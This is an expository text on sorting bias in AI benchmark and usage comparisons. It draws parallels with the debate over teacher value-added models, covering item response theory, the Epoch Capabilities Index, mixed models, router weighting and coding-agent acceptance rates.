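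A more basic problem is that AI benchmarks have thousands of questions and often only a few dozen AI models, whereas school tests usually have far more pupils than questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six real benchmarks. They found that the traditional ways of fitting these formulas could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and that the faster ways could give unreliable model rankings and question estimates when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities were bunched or lopsided.

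In the simulations in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), plain averages became unreliable when many results were missing and items differed widely in difficulty, while item response theory recovered the true ranking. But the simulated data came from a two-parameter item response model, which gave the method an advantage it may not have with real data.

### Epoch AI's common scale

Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* paper uses the two-parameter formula to join benchmarks from different years. Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as a single item, because results on individual questions are often unavailable:

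$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is an AI model's capability, $D_b$ is a benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one. It then adjusts them to bring the predicted scores close to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values, which is a form of shrinkage. The fit uses no information about release dates or computing power, and it skips missing scores.

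To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, which correspond to expected scores of about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The best AI models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. No single benchmark could have measured this improvement over several years, because early models score near zero on hard benchmarks and recent models score near 100% on easy ones.

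The predictions are fairly good where there is enough data, explaining on average 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% for those with more than 40. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, where Gemini models did better than predicted. A single capability number doesn't show these strengths and weaknesses, which also make some AI models poor choices for comparing the difficulty of benchmarks. Claude results, for example, would make a coding benchmark look easier, compared with GeoBench, than Gemini results would.

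When almost every AI model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where a hard benchmark looks much the same as an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The method also treats each benchmark as a single item, so its results depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

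Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two ratings have no margin of error, and the interval around any other rating shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

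Because the index fits all the results together, a new result for one AI model can slightly change the rating of another. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers may publish only their most flattering scores. It runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Selective publishing also creates a missing-data problem, because the formula treats a score that a developer withheld the same as one that nobody measured.

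### Mixed models

A generalised linear mixed model treats the effects of items as random, as Sanders did with the effects of teachers:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y_{mi} = 1) = \mu + \beta_m + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2)$$

The logit is the log of the odds, $\mu$ is the overall level, $\beta_m$ is the effect of the AI model and $u_i$ is the effect of the item, which is positive for easy items. This is the one-parameter model with the added assumption that item effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. The main estimates are the AI models' effects and $\sigma_u$, the spread of the item effects. Centring the item effects on zero provides one reference point, and the evaluator provides the other by setting one AI model's effect to zero or making the AI models' effects average zero.

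The approach can be adapted to different test designs. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used it on AI models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, with a constant for each AI model and each question and a random effect for each paper. It found no evidence of a difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and four other AI models. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compared versions of Gemini on 428 items in nine subtests, with random effects for items and subtests.

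*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes nested statistical models in which repeated attempts belong to items, items to subdomains, and subdomains to domains. The models pull each estimate toward the average of similar tasks, which is called shrinkage, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. Shrinkage is most useful for expensive tests of AI agents, where an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results.

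The bell curve assumption can bias the comparison, though. Fitted to A's and B's results without C, a mixed model would still produce a comparison, and it would put A ahead. The model assumes that the easy and hard sets are random samples from the same population, so B's lower score would show up as lower ability. A milder form of this error occurs when there is little overlap, because the statistical model pulls the estimated difficulty of rarely used items toward the average. If strong AI models tend to be given the hard items, they then get too little credit. Giving each set its own average difficulty removes the same-population assumption, but the comparison then needs C again.

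### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published the fullest official account of mixed models for AI evaluation, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). The report distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is an AI model's expected score on the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is its expected score on the wider population of similar questions.

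The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the uncertainty differs. Suppose an AI model attempts each of $n$ items $K$ times. Let $W$ be the average variance between attempts at the same item, and $B$ the variance between items in the true success rate. Then:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nK}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{n}}$$

If an AI model scores 80% on 200 items, with within-item variance $W = 0.06$ and between-item variance $B = 0.10$, one attempt per item gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.8 for generalized accuracy. Ten attempts per item reduce these to 0.5 and 2.3. The error for generalized accuracy falls less because repeating the same questions gives no information about other questions.

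Keller and colleagues compared mixed models with simpler averages, using results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the usual standard error for an average was too large for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalized accuracy, but averaging repeated attempts gave narrower intervals, and a mixed model gave the narrowest. The accuracy estimates themselves were similar, as expected when every AI model takes the same benchmark. The study is therefore good evidence that mixed models add precision, but it does not test how well they correct for differences in the items each AI model is given.

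Some pairs of AI models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could then say that one model did better on GPQA-Diamond, but not that it is better at similar questions in general.

The mixed models also revealed differences between tasks with similar average scores. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". On the penguin task, their results were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question but varied more between questions than on the fallacies task. Repeated attempts would therefore do more to reduce the uncertainty on the fallacies task, and new questions would do more on the penguin task.

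Generalized accuracy depends on what "similar questions" means. GPQA-Diamond contains only questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the result applies at most to other questions filtered in the same way, not to science questions in general.

### Where difficulty estimates come from

The methods so far learn difficulty from the AI models' own results, which is circular. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AI models are more capable if they score well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks are more difficult if capable AI models cannot score highly on them. The circularity does not make the answer arbitrary. The linking example is circular in the same way, and its four equations have exactly one solution once the zero point is set.

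Difficulty is always measured relative to the AI models in the data. If most of them come from one developer, items that suit that developer's training will look easy. A model from another developer that happens to get many of those items will then look weaker than it is.

A simpler method measures an item's difficulty by the share of AI models that solved it. This share should exclude the model being evaluated. Suppose four reference models answer every item, and the evaluated model beats their average by 10 points on the items it answers. If its own answers count toward the success rate, they make up a fifth of it, and the lead appears to be only 8 points. With 49 reference models, the lead would appear to be 9.8 points.

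When AI models serve as each other's references, leaving each model out of its own reference average creates a smaller error by exaggerating the gaps between models. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on the same items, their differences from the average of the other two are +15, 0 and −15 points, so gaps of 10 points become gaps of 15. A fixed reference group that contains none of the models under comparison avoids both errors, as does two-way fixed effects, which estimates all the models' abilities together.

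Raw success rates can also mislead, because a hard item that only strong AI models attempted can look easier than an easy item that only weak ones attempted. Estimating ability and difficulty together corrects for this if the sets of items the models attempted overlap enough. Evaluators can also estimate difficulties once and hold them fixed, as adaptive tests such as Fluid Benchmarking do. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does this for subjects such as mathematics. It takes difficulties from the general index and re-estimates only the capabilities. Fixing the difficulties prevents new results from changing the scale, but any errors in the original difficulties remain.

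Human judgement avoids this circularity entirely, since it doesn't depend on any AI model's results. But people and AI models can find different things hard. Keller and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the difficulty labels that question writers gave GPQA-Diamond items and the items' difficulty for the 22 AI models. The writers may also have misjudged how hard the questions were for people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models, which makes it difficult to put both on one scale. The evaluator METR uses a more objective human measure, the time skilled people need to finish a task.

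Language models can also predict difficulty from the text of a question, before anyone has answered it. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested this on questions from two US medical licensing exams, one for doctors and one for physician assistants. Six language models rated each question's difficulty and also judged which of two questions was harder. A formula much like the one-parameter model turned the paired judgements into a difficulty scale. Thirteen language models also answered the questions, and their errors and uncertainty served as further predictors of difficulty.

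Paired judgements worked better than ratings, and adding the answers helped only slightly. The best combinations had rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.49 with the real difficulty for human candidates, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best system in a 2024 competition on the doctors' exam had reached 0.25. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the best combinations by simply rating each question.

These correlations are still too low for a full adjustment. A correlation of 0.45 to 0.49 means that the predictions capture roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation in difficulty, so adjusting for the predictions might remove only that share of a difficulty gap between the items given to two AI models. The correlations are also for difficulty for people, and predictions of difficulty for AI models could be better or worse. Xiong and colleagues suggest a more modest use, supplementing real responses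 with predictions while responses are scarce.

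## Does sorting bias value-added scores in schools?

Sorting, the non-random matching of pupils to teachers, badly biases value-added scores that ignore pupils' earlier results. Most of the bias disappears when the model controls for those results. By 2017, the main estimates of the remaining bias ranged from about 3%, which was not clearly different from zero, to about 15%. These percentages measure how much ratings overstate the differences between teachers on average, and errors for individual teachers can be larger.

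### Rothstein's placebo test

Head teachers often assign pupils to teachers for reasons that school records leave out, such as a child's personality, a parent's request or a teacher's skill with hyperactive children. The economist Jesse Rothstein looked for this hidden sorting with a placebo test, which checks for an effect where none is possible. A fifth-grade teacher cannot change what pupils learned in fourth grade, yet *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010) found that fifth-grade teachers in North Carolina had large "effects" on fourth-grade gains. Gain-score models, lagged-score models and models that compare each pupil's gain with the same pupil's usual gain all failed the test.

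To see how such a failure could point to bias, suppose two pupils, Ana and Ben, both score 0.3 at the end of fourth grade. Ana also scored 0.3 the year before, while Ben scored −0.3. Ben's jump was probably partly luck, so he is likely to do worse than Ana in fifth grade with the same teacher. A lagged-score model predicts the same fifth-grade score for both. A teacher with a class of pupils like Ana will therefore look better than an equally good teacher with a class of pupils like Ben. In Rothstein's data, pupils who beat expectations one year did tend to fall short the next, with a correlation of about −0.2.

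### When the placebo test misleads

*Assessing the Rothstein Test* (Goldhaber and Chaplin, 2012) showed that the test can indicate bias even when value-added ratings are unbiased. State test results often arrive too late for planning the next year's classes, so a school might sort its new fifth-graders by their third-grade scores. Fifth-grade teacher assignments would then predict third-grade scores. But the ratings would still be unbiased if third-grade learning affects fifth-grade scores only through fourth-grade scores, which the value-added model already includes. The test can also wrongly indicate bias when a school keeps a group of classmates together.

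They checked the argument on simulated data for 200 schools, each with four teachers and 20 pupils per teacher. A placebo statistic above 1.11 counts as a failure.

| What decided a pupil's fifth-grade class | Placebo statistic | Biased ratings? | Correlation of ratings with true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth- and third-grade scores | 8.34 | No | 0.99 |
| Fourth-grade score and fourth-grade teacher | 8.91 | No | 1.00 |
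| Fourth-grade score alone | 1.27 | No | 1.00 |
| A hidden trait that also affects fifth-grade scores | 1.00 | Yes | 0.60 |

The correlations allow for chance error in the ratings, and every simulation also included some random assignment. The test failed even when schools used only the fourth-grade score, because it assumes a straight-line relationship between third- and fourth-grade scores, and the effects of fourth-grade teachers make that relationship curved. It also did not detect the one serious bias in the table, because it relies on earlier scores and the hidden trait was unrelated to them.

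These simulations show only what could have happened in North Carolina. Because schools probably do sort pupils, Goldhaber and Chaplin accept that errors reversing from year to year, as they did in Rothstein's study, are evidence of some bias. But when they simulated that case, the ratings still had a correlation of 0.99 with teachers' true effects. In correspondence that Goldhaber and Chaplin quote, Rothstein called his test "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias. He was mainly worried about traits that researchers cannot observe.

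*Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models* (Kinsler, 2012) raised a different problem with Rothstein's test, which mainly affects its use on models that compare pupils with their own usual gains. These models allow for schools sorting pupils by a fixed trait, such as how fast a child normally learns. If schools sort only in this way, fifth-grade teachers should be equally related to their pupils' third-grade and fourth-grade gains, and the test looks for a difference between those two relationships. It requires pupils who stayed in one school for several years, which leaves so few pupils per teacher that classes differ by chance, and it performed poorly in Kinsler's simulations.

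Kinsler then designed a test that depends less on sample size and applied it to the same group of North Carolina pupils. The value-added model still failed when a teacher's effect was assumed to last forever, but it passed when he let the effect fade at a more realistic rate. Rothstein's original test rejected even this version, so the model passed only with both the new test and the new assumption. Kinsler also found that none of the tests worked well when the model was based on a wrong assumption about how earlier teaching carries over, so his own result depends on whether his assumption about fading is right.

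More years of data can help too. Koedel and Betts (2011), in *Does Student Sorting Invalidate Value-Added Models of Teacher Effectiveness?*, found severe bias in some value-added models, but the bias was no longer statistically significant in a sufficiently detailed model that covered several years of each teacher's work. Averaging over years helps a teacher who gets an unusually difficult class once, but not one who gets the hyperactive children every year. Koedel and Betts also warned that one or two years of data may be too little to judge a new teacher.

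### Random assignment

A more direct check is to rate teachers on their past classes, give them new classes at random, and see whether the new pupils' scores differ by as much as the ratings predict. If $\mu$ is a teacher's true effect and $\hat\mu$ is the rating, the experiment estimates the slope

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(\mu, \hat\mu)}{\text{Var}(\hat\mu)}$$

which is the average difference in true effect for each one-point difference in rating. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, call $1 - \lambda$ the forecast bias. If $\lambda$ is 0.85, the forecast bias is 15%, and moving pupils to a teacher with a rating 0.20 higher raises their scores by 0.17 on average.

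Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger published an experiment of this kind in 2008, and Kane and other colleagues published another in 2013. Both suggested that the ratings had little bias, but neither was precise. Randomising pupils on a large scale is hard, and schools do not always stick to the assignments. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, puts the standard errors at around 0.2 or higher. With a standard error of 0.2, an estimate of 1 is compatible with true values from about 0.6 to 1.4.

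### The teacher-switching design

Chetty and colleagues got a far more precise estimate from ordinary staff changes. They used about 18 million test scores from New York City and linked more than a million children to their parents' tax records.

Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size. One teacher leaves, and the replacement's rating is 0.30 higher. If the ratings are right and the new pupils are much like last year's, the average score for the whole grade should rise by 0.10. It doesn't matter how the head teacher divides the pupils among the three classes, because the comparison covers the entire grade. Across many schools, the slope comes from the regression

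$$\Delta A = a + \lambda\,\Delta Q + \Delta\chi$$

where $\Delta A$ is the change in a grade's average score from one year to the next, $\Delta Q$ is the change in its teachers' average rating, and $\Delta\chi$ is the change in everything else that affects scores. The design works only if $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta\chi$ are unrelated. It would overstate $\lambda$ if, for example, schools in neighbourhoods that were getting richer also attracted better teachers.

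Chetty and colleagues calculated each rating from classes outside the two years being compared, so that a lucky class couldn't raise both the rating and the score. They estimated $\lambda$ at 0.974, a forecast bias of 2.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the bias had an upper limit of 9.1%.

They also looked separately at the arrival of teachers rated in the top 5%. Scores in the teacher's grade rose by 0.042 SDs in the year of arrival. The same pupils' scores from a year earlier, before they met the teacher, were only 0.008 SDs higher than those of the previous group. Gains therefore improved by about 0.035 SDs, close to the 0.042 predicted from the ratings.

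Other checks suggested little sorting. Chetty and colleagues used the tax records to test whether parents' income, home ownership and similar traits could explain the ratings, and found that leaving those traits out caused a forecast bias of at most 0.3%. Leaving out the score from two years earlier, the kind of history that separates Ana from Ben, caused a bias of about 2%. In middle schools, where maths and English have different teachers, changes in the maths teachers' ratings had no clear effect on English scores.

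Andrew Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger repeated the study in Los Angeles and, according to Chetty and colleagues, also found no forecast bias, even though teachers there differed much more from one another.

### Rothstein's comment and the reply

Rothstein then ran the same analysis on North Carolina data and got almost the same result. When he compared grades and subjects within the same school and year, his slope was 1.030, compared with 0.957 in New York. But he disputed the interpretation because the design failed a placebo test. When a grade's average teacher rating rose by 0.10, the incoming pupils' scores from the year before were already about 0.014 higher. A simpler version of the test, which adjusted only for differences between years, gave 0.023 in both North Carolina and New York and 0.027 in Los Angeles. Some of the rise in scores that Chetty and colleagues had credited to new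 teachers might therefore have come from stronger pupils.

Rothstein traced much of the problem to missing classes. A teacher who appears in the data for only one year has no other classes from which to calculate a rating, so the main analysis left out that teacher and their pupils. In both places, teachers with higher ratings tended to get stronger pupils. Leaving out a highly rated teacher's class therefore tends to lower both the grade's average rating and its average score, which makes the two correlated for reasons unrelated to teaching.

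Rothstein restored these classes and gave their teachers an average rating. In the simpler version, the slope in North Carolina fell from 1.097 to 0.936. Chetty and colleagues had already reported a similar drop in New York, from 0.974 to 0.877. After trying several ways of allowing for changes in the pupils, he settled on a slope of about 0.85.

Chetty and colleagues blame the drop on the average ratings. If an excellent teacher works in the district for only one year, treating that teacher as average misstates the change in staff quality and can pull the slope down. When they used only grades in which every teacher had a rating, the slope was 0.990. In their reply, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers: Reply to Rothstein*, they also argue that the new placebo test would reject a valid design. Ratings are based partly on earlier results from the same school, so a good year for the whole school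 can raise both the teachers' ratings and the incoming pupils' earlier scores.

Rothstein answered both points. First, fewer than a third of the grades had complete ratings, which made the 0.990 imprecise, and a study of high-school teachers that also used only complete data found 0.832. Second, the shrinkage formula itself gives a teacher with no data an average rating. Such errors flatten the slope only if teachers in the same school resemble each other, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.15 to 0.2.

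To answer the point about the placebo test, he replaced pupils' earlier scores with predictions based only on traits that a good year for the school cannot change, such as age, ethnicity and eligibility for free lunches. The slope was smaller, at 0.035, but still clearly above zero, and it vanished when he restored the missing classes.

This last result is hard to dismiss as an accident of how test scores enter the ratings, and it supports Rothstein's view that the missing classes caused problems. But it doesn't establish that the forecast bias is 15%. After allowing for changes in the pupils, his estimates for North Carolina imply a bias of 7% to 11% without the average ratings and 10% to 17% with them.

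### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Even if forecast bias were zero, some teachers could still be rated unfairly. The four invented teachers below have so much data that chance no longer affects their ratings.

| Teacher | Rating | True effect | Error in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| B | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| D | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

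The two teachers rated +0.10 have an average true effect of +0.10, and the two rated −0.10 average −0.10. Replacing a low-rated teacher with a high-rated one therefore raises scores by 0.20 on average, as the ratings predict. Yet all four ratings are wrong. B and C, for example, are equally good, but B is rated 0.20 higher. This could happen if B's pupils always had private tutors and C's always had trouble at home, and the school's records showed neither.

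Rothstein and Chetty and colleagues give the general relationship. If $b$ is the lasting error in a teacher's rating, then

$$\lambda = \frac{V(\mu) + \text{Cov}(\mu, b)}{V(\mu) + V(b) + 2\,\text{Cov}(\mu, b)}$$

where $V$ is a variance. The forecast bias is zero either when there are no lasting errors or when $\text{Cov}(\mu, b) = -V(b)$, so that good teachers' ratings tend to be too low and poor teachers' too high by just the right amount. In the table, the errors have a variance of 0.01, half the variance of the true effects, and the covariance is −0.01.

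Chetty and colleagues call this a knife-edge case, since an exact cancellation would be a coincidence. They conclude that ratings with no forecast bias are unlikely to be biased for individual teachers. But exact and near cancellation can't be distinguished using an estimate with a margin of error. Rothstein cites a North Carolina study by Horváth that found a correlation of −0.3 between teachers' true effects and the errors in their ratings. With that correlation, $\lambda$ would stay between 1.00 and 1.03 even if the SD of lasting errors were as much as 30% of the SD of true effects. The New York study could not have distinguished any of those values from 1.

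The errors would be larger if Rothstein's estimate of 0.85 is right. If they are uncorrelated with teachers' true effects, their variance would be 18% of the variance in true effects, and more than a quarter of the teachers rated in the bottom tenth would not belong there. If the correlation is −0.3, those figures would rise to 32% and more than a third. These calculations exclude random noise. With three years of data per teacher and a typical amount of noise, Rothstein estimates that nearly half of the teachers rated in the bottom tenth would not belong there.

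School lotteries provide a check on both kinds of bias. When a popular school admits pupils by lottery, the winners and losers differ only by chance, so the difference in their later scores measures the school's effect. Joshua Angrist and colleagues compared such effects with value-added ratings of schools in Boston. According to Rothstein, they estimated $\lambda$ at 0.86 with a standard error of 0.08, which is not clearly different from 1. But a more powerful test rejected the hypothesis that every school's rating was free of lasting error. These results may not apply to teachers, because families have more say over a child's school than over the child's teacher there.

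### What the two sides agreed on

By 2017 the two sides largely agreed on the calculations. Rothstein had reproduced the main New York results in North Carolina, and Chetty and colleagues had confirmed in their own data that incoming pupils' earlier scores changed along with the teachers' ratings. Both had found that schools group pupils partly by their past gains, and that controlling for those gains makes little difference to the ratings. Rothstein also described the switching method as a major advance.

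They still disagreed about whether the switching design was valid, how to treat teachers with no rating, and how much bias remained. The answers also affect Chetty and colleagues' claim that pupils of highly rated teachers are more likely to attend college and earn more as adults. If ratings partly reflect pupils' family backgrounds, those backgrounds may explain some of that advantage. Rothstein found much smaller long-run effects when he controlled for differences between pupils, but Chetty and colleagues replied that his controls make the estimates unreliable.

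### Why earlier scores matter so much

The dispute over whether forecast bias is 3% or 15% concerns value-added models that already include students' earlier scores. Chetty and colleagues also used teacher switches to measure the bias in models with fewer controls.

| What the value-added model controls for | Forecast bias |
|---|---|
| Only the year and grade | 66% |
| Pupil, class and school traits, but no earlier scores | 45% |
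| Last year's score in the same subject | 10% |
| Last year's scores in maths and English | 5% |
| All of the above, plus class and school average scores | 3% |

Rothstein's objection about missing classes applies to these estimates too, so the true figures may be somewhat higher, but that would hardly change the contrast between the rows. Controlling for a single earlier score removes far more bias than controlling for a long list of facts about a pupil's ethnicity, disabilities, absences and classmates.

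One reason is that head teachers seem to assign pupils mainly by last year's results and factors correlated with them. Those results also capture much of the influence of family background. Children from richer families have somewhat better-rated teachers, but Chetty and colleagues found that this link vanished after controlling for last year's score. Also controlling for last year's score in the other subject roughly halves the remaining bias.

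In an AI evaluation, estimated difficulty takes the place of last year's score. Adjusting only for a prompt's topic, language and length would be more like rating teachers using only pupils' traits, the method that left a bias of 45%.

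## Does sorting distort comparisons of AI systems in use?

Sorting can make an AI system in use look better or worse than it is when compared with others. A stronger system looks worse if people or software give it harder work, and a system looks better if its users are more skilled or ask only for what it does well. Usage data from 2026 show each of these patterns but rarely include task difficulty, so the total bias is unknown.

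### When users choose the AI model

Anthropic found that Claude's users favour Opus for better-paid tasks. For every extra $10 an hour that a task would earn a human worker, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 points among developers who connect Claude to their own software. If better-paid tasks are also harder, a raw comparison understates Opus's lead over the cheaper AI models.

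The bias from sorting may be modest. In developers' traffic from November 2025, Anthropic found a success rate of around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. If long tasks made up 60% of one AI model's work and 40% of another's, and short tasks the rest, that difference alone would put the first model's success rate about 3 percentage points below the second's.

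Anthropic points out that if users avoid giving Claude tasks they expect it to fail, its success rates overstate what it can do. Such avoidance inflates the scores of all AI models, but the effect is largest when users know a model's weaknesses best.

Skilled users can raise a system's score too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a programming tool. Novices' sessions had hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time. For users with at least intermediate expertise, the rate was 28% to 33%, even after adjustment for the type and estimated value of the work. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link. Still, a tool that mostly attracts experts will probably have a higher success rate than an equally good tool that attracts beginners.

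### When software chooses

A router, which picks an AI model for each request, can reverse a ranking by doing its job well. Suppose half of all prompts are hard, and a router sends 80% of the hard ones and 20% of the easy ones to the stronger of two AI models. With these invented success rates, the weaker one comes out ahead:

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Average on an even mix | Average after routing |
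|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI model | 90% | 60% | 75% | 66% |
| Weaker AI model | 85% | 30% | 57.5% | 74% |

If the router chose partly at random and recorded the probabilities, an evaluator can undo the sorting by weighting each response by one divided by the chance that its AI model would receive that prompt. The stronger model had a 20% chance of receiving an easy prompt and an 80% chance of receiving a hard one, so its easy prompts count five times and its hard prompts 1.25 times. This weighting brings the model's average back to 75%.

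Like direct standardisation, the method fails if the router sends every hard prompt to the stronger model. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general problem with routing records, which contain no results for the AI models that the router did not choose. The problem also affects developers who train a new router on an old one's records. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) proposes a training method that accounts for the old router's choices, and this method beat other routing methods on public benchmarks.

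Sorting is easier to correct for when a router chooses the AI model than when users do. A router that looks only at the prompt uses information the evaluator also has. But a user may choose a model because of a tight deadline or a previous failure, and the records may show neither.

### When better systems get harder work

People may also give an AI system harder tasks as it improves, which hides some of the improvement. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, and a University of Chicago professor studied developers at 500 companies. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that complex messages increased by 68% between July 2025 and March 2026, and simple ones by 22%. Developers first used better AI models for more of the same work and took on more complex tasks after four to six weeks. A new AI model's success rate may therefore be higher in its first month than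 a few months later, even if the model has not changed.

This shift may affect average scores only slightly. If half the messages were complex at the start, those growth rates would raise the complex share to 58%. If the success rate were 15 points lower on complex messages, the shift would hide about 1 point of improvement.

Claude Code users also moved to more valuable work between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value of an average session rose by 27%, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Success rates rose over the same period, so any increase in difficulty offset only part of the improvement.

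A change in task difficulty within a category is harder to detect. Anthropic warns that a better AI model might show no gain in its usage data, because users may bring harder versions of what looks like the same task. Adjusting for the type of task would not correct for this.

### Five coding agents compared by task

Coding agents are programs that use an AI model to write code and submit it with little supervision. Each submission is a pull request, a proposed change that a software project can merge (accept) or reject. Researchers have used AIDev, a public dataset of these pull requests, to compare agents.

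*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests that five agents made between December 2024 and July 2025. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. The agents also did different mixes of work. For example, bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests, and new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's.

To account for differences in the mix of tasks, Pinna and colleagues compared pairs of agents within each type of task. Only 6 of the 64 comparisons were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Five of the six concerned bug fixes, where projects accepted 83.0% of Codex's pull requests and 45.6% of Devin's. Codex also had the highest overall acceptance rate, at 77.9%.

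Many of the groups were small, so the other 58 comparisons do not show that the agents were equally good. Claude Code's 92.3% for documentation, the highest of any agent, represents about 12 of 13 requests. But the tests treated requests to the same project as independent, which can make differences look more certain than they are.

Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while the share of its work devoted to new features grew by 9.8 points. Pinna and colleagues suggest that the rise may therefore understate Devin's improvement. The effect is probably small, since replacing documentation with features on that scale would lower the rate by only about 1.6 points. If features instead replaced bug fixes, which Devin handled poorly, the shift could have raised the rate.

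The comparison also depends on the period it covers. Devin and Copilot both had a rate of 68.0% in the 11 weeks when all five agents were active, but Devin was 6 percentage points behind over the whole period. All these results describe the agents of 2024 and 2025, so they cannot be used to rank today's versions.

### Why task type is a weak stand-in for difficulty

Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, give acceptance rates by agent and task for a larger set of 33,596 AIDev requests. Direct standardisation can use those rates to give every agent the same mix of tasks:

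| Agent | Acceptance rate | Rate with a common task mix |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 64.7% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 42.8% |

Adjusting for task type changes no rate by more than about half a point, which is within the rounding error of the published figures. Differences in task type therefore explain almost none of the 40-point gap between Codex and Copilot. The agents may really have differed that much, or their tasks may have differed in ways the labels do not show. A "bug fix" can mean correcting a typo or tracking down a fault that appears once a month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that projects may merge Codex's requests faster because developers give it simpler, better-defined tasks.

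Acceptance also depends heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked only at changes meant to make software run faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent requests accepted 33% of these changes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. This 51-point gap within one type of task is larger than the 29-point gap between the most and least accepted main task types in Pinna and colleagues' data. Some of the gap may still reflect differences between agents, since the record of a project that has used only Codex depends on how good Codex is.

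Comparing agents within the same project would help, but few projects allow it. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 285 of 392 repositories (where projects keep their code) had received requests from only one of the five agents. A high acceptance rate in those repositories could come from a good agent or a lenient project, and the two can be separated only in the other 107.

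The person behind the agent also matters. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) examined 64 features of pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether a project merged the request. This held for both human-written and agent-written requests.

### What successive controls did to one result

In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same 33,596 requests to ask whether projects merge an agent's work more often when a person has helped. They checked each request's commits, which are saved sets of code changes, for a line naming a co-author. Projects merged 53.8% of requests with such a line and 79.8% of those without, so co-authorship seemed to lower the merge rate by 26.0 points.

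The gap was a case of Simpson's paradox. Codex submitted 65% of all requests and had the highest merge rate, but only 1.2% of its requests named a co-author. Among Copilot's requests, those that named a co-author had a merge rate 41.2 percentage points higher than those that did not. Among Devin's, the difference was 33.5 points.

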